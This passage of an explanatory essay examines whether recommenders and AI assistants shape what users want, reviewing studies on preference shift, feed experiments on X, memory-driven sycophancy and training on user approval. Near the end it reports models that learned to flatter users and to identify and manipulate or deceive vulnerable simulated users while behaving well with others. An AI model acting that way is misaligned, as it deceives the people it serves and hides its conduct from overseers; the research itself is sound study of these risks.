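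| Changed defaults: switch a random group's starting option and leave them alone | How much use continues without a fresh decision, especially beside a group that has to choose again | Whether people who stay like the product or have forgotten about it, unless a second group makes an active choice |
| Staggered roll-out: compare places that get a service at different times | The effect on a whole community, including shops and social norms; the effect of longer exposure once every place has the service | Reasons why the company chose some places first; spillovers between places; which individuals changed, and why |

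## What does asking people about their preferences reveal?

Search records showed who stayed with Bing after being paid to try it, but researchers had to ask to find out that many of these people had simply forgotten to switch back. Answers can reveal things that behaviour doesn't, but they aren't a sure guide to people's real preferences, because a technology can shape what people say as well as what they do. People's answers can also depend on whether the answer has consequences for them, how the question is worded, and what is on the screen when they answer.

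### Answers that cost nothing

*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they do choose when the choice has consequences. A shopper who tells a survey they would pay $8 for next-day delivery doesn't have to pay it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, warn that behaviour in hypothetical choices may be very noisy and easily swayed by irrelevant details. They used a common remedy from experimental economics, asking participants to make many choices and then carrying out one picked at random. Any choice might be the one carried out, so participants have a reason to take each one seriously.

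Real stakes make an answer more trustworthy, but they don't make it less shaped. The impatient customer really would pay the $8.

Hypothetical bias also doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between groups. Suppose everyone overstates what they would pay for next-day delivery by $2. If people who were randomly given the service for a year say $7, and people who weren't say $4, the true figures are $5 and $2, and the difference of $3 is still correct. The difference would be wrong if one group exaggerated more than the other, which could easily happen because people who have never used a service have less idea what they would pay for it.

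### Answers that depend on the question

A *constructed preference* is one that a person works out when asked, instead of recalling it from memory. Kanwal and Tran draw on research by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who found that people's preferences can vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone can have one of two bets:

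- a safe bet, with a 90 percent chance of winning $10, worth $9 on average
- a long shot, with a 20 percent chance of winning $50, worth $10 on average.

People take the safe bet when asked to choose between the two, but they put a higher price on the long shot, $14 compared with $8 for the safe bet. If they acted on both answers, they could swap the long shot for the safe bet, sell the safe bet for $8, and then pay $14 to get the long shot back. They would end up with the bet they started with and $6 less.

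One explanation is that people who have to answer in dollars pay more attention to the $50 prize. But people may give the odds too much weight when they choose, so choosing may not be a neutral method either. People may not have a settled ranking that either question could uncover.

People don't construct every preference from scratch. Hardly anyone would rank $10 above $50, however they were asked. The form of the question probably matters most when the comparison is close or unfamiliar, such as how much it is worth to get a lamp a day sooner. A retailer that asks customers to choose a delivery speed one year and to price it the next could easily conclude that their preferences had changed when only the question had.

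### When the screen suggests an answer

Online services often show people a rating just before asking for theirs. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues tested the effect in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from one to five stars. The researchers told some of them that a recommender system predicted they would give it 1.5 stars, and told others that it predicted 4.5. Both numbers were made up. People who saw the high number before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, those who saw the low one gave it 2.78, and those who saw no prediction gave it 3.22. The difference between the high and low groups is 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment.

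The second experiment used a real recommender system, which picked a programme for each of 197 people. The researchers showed some of them the system's true prediction of their rating, and raised or lowered it by 1.5 stars for others. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the true predictions in the raised group and 0.12 below them in the lowered group. A three-star difference in the prediction shown therefore moved people's ratings by about half a star. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each extra star in the prediction raised their ratings by about 0.35 stars.

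The prediction may not have changed how much these people liked the programmes. In the first experiment, it had about the same effect when people saw it after the episode, too late to change how much they enjoyed watching. This suggests that it influenced them as they worked out their answer. But they weren't just copying it. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the difference between the high and low groups shrank to 0.25 stars and could have been due to chance. People seem to have treated the prediction as information about how good the programme was, or how much someone like them ought to enjoy it.

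Predictions can also affect what people will pay. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review experiments in which people could buy songs by naming their own price. Raising a song's predicted rating by one star increased what people were willing to pay by almost 20 percent, even though they had to listen to a sample first. So the effect extends beyond how people use a rating scale. By contrast, a list of recommended items without ratings had no detectable effect on how people rated the items.

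A change in someone's rating is therefore a change in their stated preference, and the price they will pay can change with it. But this doesn't show a lasting change in what they like. Adomavicius and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied whether the effect lasts even a day. Researchers could test this by inviting the viewers back a week later and letting them choose between another episode of the comedy and something else, with no predictions on the screen.

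### Liking what we chose

People's choices might also change their later answers. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced a method for studying this, now called the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls, which psychologists call spreading. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about having given up something good and so decide that it wasn't so good after all.

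More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that this method would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. They assumed only that people's preferences partly guide both their ratings and their choices, and that the ratings are imperfect.

Suppose a person's lasting liking for two posters is 6.5 and 7.5 out of ten. Ratings vary a little from day to day, and today the person gives both posters a 7. The experimenter sees a tie and asks them to choose. They take the poster they like better with a probability of 80 percent. When they rate the posters again, the average ratings will be 6.5 and 7.5, because that is how much they have liked them all along. If they chose the better-liked poster, it has gone up by half a point and the other has gone down by half a point, a spread of 1. If they chose the other poster, the spread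 is −1. The average spread is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 points,

although the person's liking for the posters never changed. The choice simply revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed.

Chen and Risen had people rate the items twice and choose only afterwards. Between the two ratings, the items people went on to choose had already gained on the ones they rejected, which the choice can't have caused. Subtracting this gain from the gain seen in the usual order, where people choose between the two ratings, gives an estimate of the effect of choosing. Chen and Risen found no such effect in their first experiment and borderline evidence of one in their second, which made the choice more important.

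Another solution is to make sure that the choice can't reveal an existing preference. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes an experiment in which people saw nonsense letters flashed too briefly to read and believed they were choosing between holiday destinations. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked. The paper also combines four studies that had dealt with the problem and finds an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of older research. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), a much larger review covering 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants, finds an effect of 0.40.

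Choosing therefore does seem to change how people rate things, though less than psychologists once thought. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether it also changes later choices about money. They first offered people pairs of bets in which one was plainly better, and decided at random whether a particular bet would be the better or the worse of its pair, so chance effectively determined which bets people chose. They then paired each of those bets with a new one, making eight pairs with no obvious winner. People who had chosen the original bets picked them again 6.05 times out of eight on average, and people who had rejected the same bets picked them 6.02 times. But choosing a plainly better bet involves no sacrifice and so should cause no dissonance, which means the result doesn't rule out an effect when people give something up, as the lamp customer does by paying for speed.

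It is also unclear how long these effects last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an early study of job ratings in which the effect appeared after 15 minutes and was gone after 90, though that study used the uncorrected method.

Chen and Risen's objection also applies to companies' research. Suppose a retailer surveys customers who rate next-day and four-day delivery equally, sees which of them sign up for next-day delivery, and surveys them again a year later. Those who signed up will probably rate next-day delivery higher than before, even if using it didn't change their preferences, because some of them had liked it better from the start.

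### What asking can do that watching can't

Despite these problems, asking can reveal preferences that people have no way to act on. No student can choose a university where nobody uses TikTok, but researchers could ask students how much attending one would be worth to them. Asking can also distinguish between motives that look the same in usage records. Someone may reply to a post because they enjoyed it or because it made them furious, and a platform that counts replies treats both as a success.

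In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter showed its users with what those users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the feed Twitter ranked by predicted engagement and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

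Overall, users liked the tweets in the engagement feed slightly better than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). The engagement feed's tweets were also angrier (by 0.47) and more hostile to people on the other political side (by 0.24). Yet experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. So at least for political tweets, what kept people on the platform differed from what they said they wanted.

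Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user had most wanted to see. It contained less anger and fewer partisan tweets, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's considered answers can apparently be as partisan as their clicks. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a larger selection might have included civil tweets from the other side that users would have welcomed.

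Neither feed shows what people would have wanted without Twitter. Milli and colleagues point out that users tend to follow accounts the ranking algorithm has shown them, so over time the algorithm affects the chronological feed too.

A later study, described in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, instead of about particular posts. The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. This is weaker evidence about what people want to see, because they may want to read posts that conflict with their values. Someone who prizes humility may still enjoy reading about boastful celebrities, and someone with firm political values may want to know what their opponents think.

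### Why a longer visit can mislead a platform

A platform could get its users' wishes wrong even if its only goal were their happiness. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps. The guest who emptied it may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

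In their model, a user has a considered side, which decides whether to visit and would like to stop at some point, and an impulsive side, which sometimes moves on to the next post before the considered side can object. Let N be the average number of posts the user really wants in a visit, and M the number they go on to look at only on impulse. Each wanted post is worth v, and each post of either kind takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Then

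length of visit = N + M

net benefit = N × (v − W) − M × W.

If v is 2 and W is 1, the net benefit is N − M. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens as a platform changes its posts.

| Feed | Wanted posts (N) | Impulsive posts (M) | Length of visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More worthwhile | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More tempting | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
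| More tempting still | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen visits from 10 posts to 14, but one makes users better off and the other makes them worse off. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the two feeds apart. If the platform keeps making its posts more tempting, visits keep getting longer until M passes 10. A visit then does more harm than good, and the platform's most engaged users suddenly quit.

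Asking people whether they were glad they had stayed could help distinguish the two feeds. But Kleinberg and colleagues don't test whether people are divided in this way, and they assume that the considered side's preferences are the real ones. They also allow that a moderate amount of temptation can leave users better off if more tempting posts are also more enjoyable.

The user's preferences stay the same throughout this model, and the feed lengthens visits by appealing to impulse instead of considered wishes. A feed can therefore make people act against what they say they want without shaping what they want.

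### Better questions

To detect shaping, researchers can ask people the same question before and after they use a product, and also ask a comparison group that doesn't use it. Answering the first time may affect the second answer, because people remember what they said or start thinking about something they hadn't considered. Researchers can check for this by asking a random half of the participants only at the end. In a survey about delivery, it also helps to ask for a number of days instead of whether delivery is "fast", because two years of next-day parcels may have changed what a customer means by the word.

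Researchers can track slower changes by questioning people repeatedly. In a comparison of three feeds, researchers surveyed users every week for two months (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed was ranked by engagement, one was chronological, and the third gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. The third feed reduced users' exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before. However, enjoyment might also hold steady because people adjust their standards to what they are shown, so it would help to have users try more than one feed and then ask which they would choose.

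Asking people again after a delay can show whether their first answer was more than a passing reaction to the rating they saw. But if viewers no longer favour the comedy after a month, the effect of the rating may have worn off, or they may barely remember the episode.

Questions about second-order preferences, such as "Do you wish you wanted this less?", can reveal a conflict that a simple rating would not show. They also encourage people to give respectable answers, since few like to say they are happy to scroll all evening. An answer is more convincing if the person will give something up for it, as people did when they turned down money to keep a tool that limited their phone use.

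Researchers can also tell people how a want arose and ask whether they still have it. They could tell the comedy's viewers that the predicted rating of 4.5 was made up, and ask them to rate the episode again. If the average fell from 3.48 to about 3.2, the level among people who saw no prediction, the viewers would seem to have discarded the prediction's influence. If it fell to 2.8, they would probably be overreacting to having been fooled. Without the group that saw no prediction for comparison, any drop would look like a return to the viewers' real opinion.

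### Why a gap proves so little

Suppose a person says they want fewer political arguments in their feed but spends every evening replying to them. They may have weak self-control, they may be giving the answer that sounds best, or months of seeing such posts may have led them to enjoy arguing.

To find out, a platform could tell the person that their answer will determine what they see next month. Someone who was only being polite now has a reason to ask for the arguments. Someone with weak self-control has a reason to stick to their answer, because it will remove the temptation. The answers wouldn't show whether the feed created the taste. To test that, the platform would need a trial like the one imagined for delivery, in which it randomly assigns people different feeds for several months and then shows everyone the same posts.

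A technology can also shape preferences without creating a gap between what people say and what they do. The lamp customer's words and behaviour agree, but two years of fast delivery may have changed both.

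## Can a system that learns from its users change what they want?

A recommender can get more clicks by predicting more accurately what people like, or by changing what they like so that their tastes are easier to predict or satisfy. Optimising for engagement rewards both, because the score counts clicks regardless of how the system got them.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) treats this problem as one case of a more general one, in which a system changes the data it later learns from. A recommender learns from its users, so it can change its data by altering their interests or by driving some of them away. For example, a news site that runs inflammatory stories may lose its moderate readers, and its predictions may then look better because the remaining readers are more alike. Such changes aren't always bad, since a collision alarm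 that works also changes the driving it was built to predict.

The argument about changed interests goes like this:

1. A company scores its recommender on total clicks over several months.
2. Some interests bring in more clicks than others, because the platform has plenty of material on them or because people who hold them click more predictably.
3. What people see today slightly affects what they will want later.
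4. A system can therefore give up a few clicks now, by showing items that move people towards those interests, and gain more clicks later.
5. Training tries many ways of choosing items and keeps the ones with the highest totals, including any that work by moving people.

Nobody at the company has to intend this, and the software needs no concept of a preference.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument more bluntly in his book *Human Compatible*, quoted by the blogger zachfreitasgroff in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* For a system that maximises clicks, Russell writes, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than just to show people what they like to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism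 among the consequences.

A system that optimises only for the next click has no incentive to change what people will want next month. But Krueger and colleagues found that the way engineers train such a system can restore that incentive. They simulated a news site on which seeing a topic always made people more interested in it. Some of their recommenders learned individually to predict the next click. Others learned the same task in groups of 20, and after every ten steps the software replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. The grouped recommenders became accurate sooner, and their users' interests drifted faster and further. Each recommender was still predicting only the next click, but the copying favoured those whose users had already become easier to predict. A company that tests several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the most successful one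 is selecting in a similar way.

The simulated readers would have drifted under any recommender, because the researchers built the drift in. The experiment shows only that a training method can increase the drift, and the increase occurred only among recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving recommenders between groups of users, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in two simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

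### A feed with two topics

Carroll and colleagues describe the same incentive with a simple formula. Let uₜ be a list of a person's interests at time t, and xₜ a list describing the item they choose. Then

engagement at time t = uₜ · xₜ,

where the dot means multiplying each interest by the matching feature of the item and adding up the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's interest is 0.8 in cooking and 0.4 in political arguments. The platform's political videos are excellent, with features (0, 1), while its cooking videos are slightly weaker, with features (0.9, 0). On the first day,

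- a cooking video earns 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.72
- a political video earns 0.8 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.

Suppose also that each political video raises the person's interest in politics by 0.1 and lowers their interest in cooking by 0.1, until interest in politics reaches 1. Cooking videos don't change either interest.

A system that chooses each video only for its immediate score will show cooking every day and score 7.2 over ten days. If it showed politics every day instead, it would score 0.4 on the first day, rising by 0.1 a day to 1 on the seventh. Its total would be lower after a week but would reach 7.9 after ten days. So a system scored over a week does best by showing cooking, while one scored over ten days does best by turning a keen cook into someone who watches political arguments. By then the person's interest in cooking has fallen to 0.2, and judging by their clicks, the platform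 is giving them exactly what they want.

To measure how far a system has moved someone, Carroll and colleagues need a baseline. Ideally it would be the preferences the person would develop if they could see and take in everything available. Nobody can observe that, so they use the random recommender described in the first section, and call the changes that occur under it "natural preference shifts". They then take the items the person chose under the real system and ask how much less those items would have been worth to someone with the baseline preferences:

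distance = sum over time of (uₜ · xₜ − baseline uₜ · xₜ).

If the random feed in the example alternates between the topics, starting with cooking, the person's interest in each topic averages 0.6 over the ten days. The table shows the value of each plan's videos according to the preferences the person has during the plan, their initial preferences, and their natural ones.

| Plan for ten days | Value by actual preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
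|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking every day | 7.2 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 19.8 |
| Politics every day | 7.9 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 17.9 |

The cooking plan is at a distance of 0 from the person's initial preferences, and the political plan is at 3.9. The distances from their natural preferences are nearly the same, at 1.8 and 1.9. A random feed reflects what the platform stocks, and this one is half political, so it would also have made the person more interested in politics.

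Carroll and colleagues therefore train some of their systems to maximise the total of all three values instead of engagement alone, and the cooking plan scores best on that total.

The penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome. Someone might become interested in politics through an excellent documentary, for example, and be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless systems. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove a system's incentive to change people without giving it an incentive to keep them the same, so that people can still change their minds in response to good arguments and new evidence.

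### What happened to the simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested four recommenders on simulated users. Long-horizon systems maximise their score over a series of recommendations, while short-horizon systems maximise it for the next one only.

| System | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
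| Short-horizon | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Short-horizon with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement but came last on the total. It had moved nearly everyone's preferences into the same small region, where people clicked on things they would originally have valued at roughly nothing. With the penalty, the same kind of system came first on the total but lost about 30 percent of its engagement. The short-horizon system moved people in the same direction, though less strongly, so optimizing only for the next click isn't a complete safeguard.

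The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules by which their preferences changed. At each step, users shifted towards preferences that their expected feed would better satisfy, rather like Elster's fox. Users with some preferences also chose less randomly, so a system that could move people towards those preferences stood to gain from doing so. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences. Real platforms may not have that property.

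The penalty might still be practical, because it worked without knowledge of those rules. The researchers trained a second model on records of what the simulated users had been offered and what they chose, to predict how people would change under untried recommenders. A penalised system trained entirely on these predictions scored 15.5 on the total, compared with 3.4 for an unpenalised one. But the method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. With real people, researchers could check the predicted clicks but not the preferences behind them.

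### Has this happened on real platforms?

Platforms have the means to change what their users want. Carroll and colleagues report that by 2022, researchers at YouTube and Meta were already training recommenders to maximise long-term results. It is harder to establish whether this incentive has affected users, because a feed can change three things.

Suppose someone clicks on one in five of the political videos they see, and the feed raises the number of those videos from 10 a week to 50. Their political clicks rise from two a week to ten, but only because they see more of these videos. If they start clicking on two in five, their behaviour has changed, but this could be because the feed now picks better videos or because an election is coming. To conclude that their preference has changed, we would want to see them go on choosing politics in a feed that no longer favours it.

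In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (2021), Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Facebook studied how exposure and preference might reinforce each other. In their model, people drift slightly towards recommended items they already tend to like and away from the rest. The recommender responds by narrowing its selection, which causes more drift. If a person is more likely than not to react well to an item, that chance keeps rising towards certainty without ever settling, and for other items it keeps falling towards zero. Adding more randomness to the recommendations weakens the effect.

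This shows what would follow if people drifted, but it assumes that they do. Bhagat and colleagues also describe an experiment on a real video recommender. The company lowered the ranking of videos that bordered on nudity for users who kept seeing a lot of them. These users then saw fewer of the videos, and overall engagement rose by 2 percent. The recommender had apparently been showing more of these videos than was good even for engagement, so heavy viewing was a poor guide to what people wanted. We can't tell from this result whether the recommendations had given anyone a taste for the videos.

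*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a randomized Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more recommendations for one kind of title, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer for others. This is a good way to measure how recommendations affect viewing while the changes are in place, but to look for a lasting change in taste, Netflix would need a second stage like the one in the imagined delivery trial.

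To find out whether it had changed its users' tastes, a platform would also have to stop its recommender from using what it had learned in the meantime. In a large randomised experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their new behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Much of the lasting effect came from changes in the recommender, according to the study, though an outside observer could easily have concluded that the campaign had changed people's tastes.

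### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran the most informative field experiment on feeds, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned American X users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm off as well as on.

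Switching to the algorithm led people to use X more than those who stayed on the chronological feed. It also made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, a small but clear shift. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Of those who switched, 11.7 percent followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who did not. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

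Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these political views. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had already found that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one reduced engagement but did not detectably change political attitudes. Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence.

Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation. The algorithm on X showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and some users began to follow the activists. Those accounts stayed in their chronological feeds after the algorithm was turned off. If people who had switched to the algorithm had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been nine percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

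This is a clear case in which withdrawing a technology doesn't restore the baseline, because switching feeds doesn't undo people's earlier choices about whom to follow. It is also good evidence of shaping, since following an account is a revealed preference and fewer people would have followed these accounts without the algorithm.

But people go on following an account unless they decide to stop, so some may have kept the accounts out of inattention, like the people who forgot to switch back from Bing. The changed opinions could also come from learning, or from having read different news. A stronger test of taste would be to clear everyone's list of accounts and ask them to build a new one.

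The study has other limitations. People who were already using the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they may react to an algorithm differently from other users. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but not for personality. They also relied on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. The results come from one platform under one owner, at a time when its algorithm favoured conservative posts.

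Another experiment on X, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds. This changed how those people felt about the other party. So the content of a feed can affect these feelings, even though switching between X's own two feeds did not change them.

### The case for doubt

Russell's claim is stronger than anything these experiments tested. The experiments show that a feed can change some of what people think and do, but not that a recommender learned to change people because doing so helped it meet its objective. X's algorithm could have promoted conservative activists simply because their posts attracted a lot of replies.

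The blogger zachfreitasgroff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change its users, but doubts that current ones do, because people are hard to change and the gains from making them more predictable would be small enough to disappear in the noise. A system could gain far more by finding what people already like. Showing someone a new YouTube channel may lead to many more clicks, but, as Stigler and Becker would presumably have agreed, this gives the person information and may leave their tastes unchanged.

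In the two-topic example, the result depends heavily on the size of the effect. If each political video raised interest in politics by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the political plan would stay behind the cooking plan for 65 days. A system would gain from the political plan only if it were scored over more than two months, and in that time the person might well leave the platform or change for unrelated reasons. Consistent with this, the weaker recommenders in Krueger and colleagues' study showed no sign of exploiting the incentive.

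On the other hand, a platform with hundreds of millions of users can detect very small effects, and it keeps selecting between versions of its feed for years. Doubts based on the recommenders of a few years ago also may not apply to more capable systems. A platform could test Russell's claim by randomly giving some users a long-horizon recommender and others a short-horizon one for six months, then showing both groups the same items. The claim would be supported if the long-horizon group had moved towards topics that were cheap to supply or easy to predict.

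Courts have started to judge the design of these products without such a test. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The jurors had to disregard the content she saw (Hindustan Times, *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*). They did not decide whether the platforms were the sole cause of her problems or whether a recommender had changed what she wanted.

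### How a stored profile can hold people back

A system that adjusts to each user can also shape preferences by keeping them from changing. The shop that ticks the next-day box for the lamp customer does this in a small way. An AI assistant that remembers years of conversations could do it across much more of a person's life, by planning, recommending and advising based on what they used to want.

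In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind work out what might follow. Their model includes a person's values, the assistant's profile of those values, and the values that would best suit the person's current circumstances. At every step:

- the profile moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's values
- the person moves a fraction α of the way towards the profile, because the assistant influences them
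- the person also moves a fraction w of the way towards what suits their circumstances, because they learn from experience.

If circumstances change at a steady speed v, the person ends up trailing behind them by

lag = (1 + α/λ) × v/w.

When v is 1 and the paper's standard settings apply (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), a person whose assistant has no influence on them (α = 0) trails what suits them by 20 units. At the standard α of 0.1, they trail by 40. The profile is always ten units behind the person, so it pulls them back by one unit at each step. To keep moving at the same speed, they have to learn twice as much from experience at each step, and in this model people learn faster only when they are further from what suits them.

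In the model, people use the assistant less when its profile no longer matches their values. But the person and the profile fall behind together, so the profile still seems accurate and the person may not notice the mismatch. A sycophantic assistant would make the mismatch even harder to detect.

Updating the profile faster reduces the lag, from 40 units to 24 when λ is 0.5. But a profile that follows every recent choice could amplify a passing interest, as in Facebook's model. If the lamp customer ordered everything overnight while they had a new baby, the system might keep prioritizing speed for them afterward.

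Tomašev and colleagues used mathematics and simulation, with no data from people. They assume that an assistant pulls users towards its profile of them, and that some set of values would serve each person best. An assistant could also help people change, for example by asking whether an old goal still matters. Whether assistants keep people from changing depends partly on how the assistants use what they remember, which researchers have begun to measure.

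### Do memories and profiles make assistants more agreeable?

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five AI models for personal advice, with and without a student's conversations or a memory profile drawn from them. Another model judged whether each answer told the user they had done anything wrong.

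Memory profiles made three of the models more agreeable, by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25 percent more agreeable when it had the full conversations, but did not change significantly with a profile. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, did not change significantly with either. Some models may therefore largely lack this tendency.

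Part of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more agreeable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 percent, after made-up conversations. But when Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain political topics, the explanations leaned further towards a student's views only if the model had guessed those views correctly.

Because users may be right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as inappropriate only when a model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to elicit agreement, and tested them on 14 models. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised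 the rate, even when it came from a different invented user. Long analytical text with no personal content slightly lowered the rate.

These results suggest that personal information makes many models more agreeable, whoever the information is about. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. It classed a sycophantic reply as specific to a profile if no more than a quarter of the invented users got one to the same question, and only 5.5 percent of sycophantic replies fit that definition. For most of the other questions, nearly all the invented users got sycophantic replies.

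An assistant that agrees with whatever its user says will also agree when the user changes their mind, so it won't necessarily tie them to their past views. It may make them surer of their current ones. The lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues describe would require an assistant that steers users towards what it has stored about them, and tests of agreement don't measure that.

A stored profile can also be wrong. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, includes questions that refer to things the user never said, to see whether the assistant will act as if the user had said them. If it does, and saves the exchange, a false memory could enter the profile that guides later advice.

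All these studies measured what models wrote, so they can't show whether a more agreeable assistant changed anyone's preferences. Testing that calls for trials on people, and a later section describes one that randomised an assistant's memory.

### Training on the user's approval

A company can also use people's reactions to train the model. Krueger and colleagues warned in 2020 that a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by making people easier to satisfy. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested a related danger by training language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the others, so the problem would be hard to spot in average results.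 Filtering out bad behaviour with other AI models helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The researchers programmed the vulnerable users to give high ratings, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a weakness, but not whether it can create one.

In more recent work, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasis agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the others. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and when they picked values at random, agreement rose in some cases and fell in others. Even so, a company could make its assistant more flattering without recording users' clicks, by instructing a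 judge to reward kindness without specifying that kindness sometimes means disagreeing.

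## Does flattering AI create a taste for flattery or meet one?

Suppose the lamp customer shouts at a courier who came a day late, feels bad about it, and asks an AI assistant whether they were in the wrong. One assistant replies that anybody would be annoyed after paying for next-day delivery. Another replies that the courier probably didn't cause the delay and deserves an apology. The customer prefers the first assistant and goes back to it after their next argument. They may just enjoy hearing that they were right, as people did long before chatbots. Or months of using agreeable assistants may have made anything short of agreement feel harsh.

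Some researchers already think that flattering AI creates a taste for flattery. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, a 2026 report from NPR, the computer scientist Ishtiaque Ahmed says people are getting addicted to AI because it keeps validating them. That would be habit formation, a much stronger claim than that people like validation.

### How approval turns into flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a model trained on large amounts of text into an assistant. Engineers first train it on examples of ideal answers. Then the model writes its own answers, the company rates them, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The ratings combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

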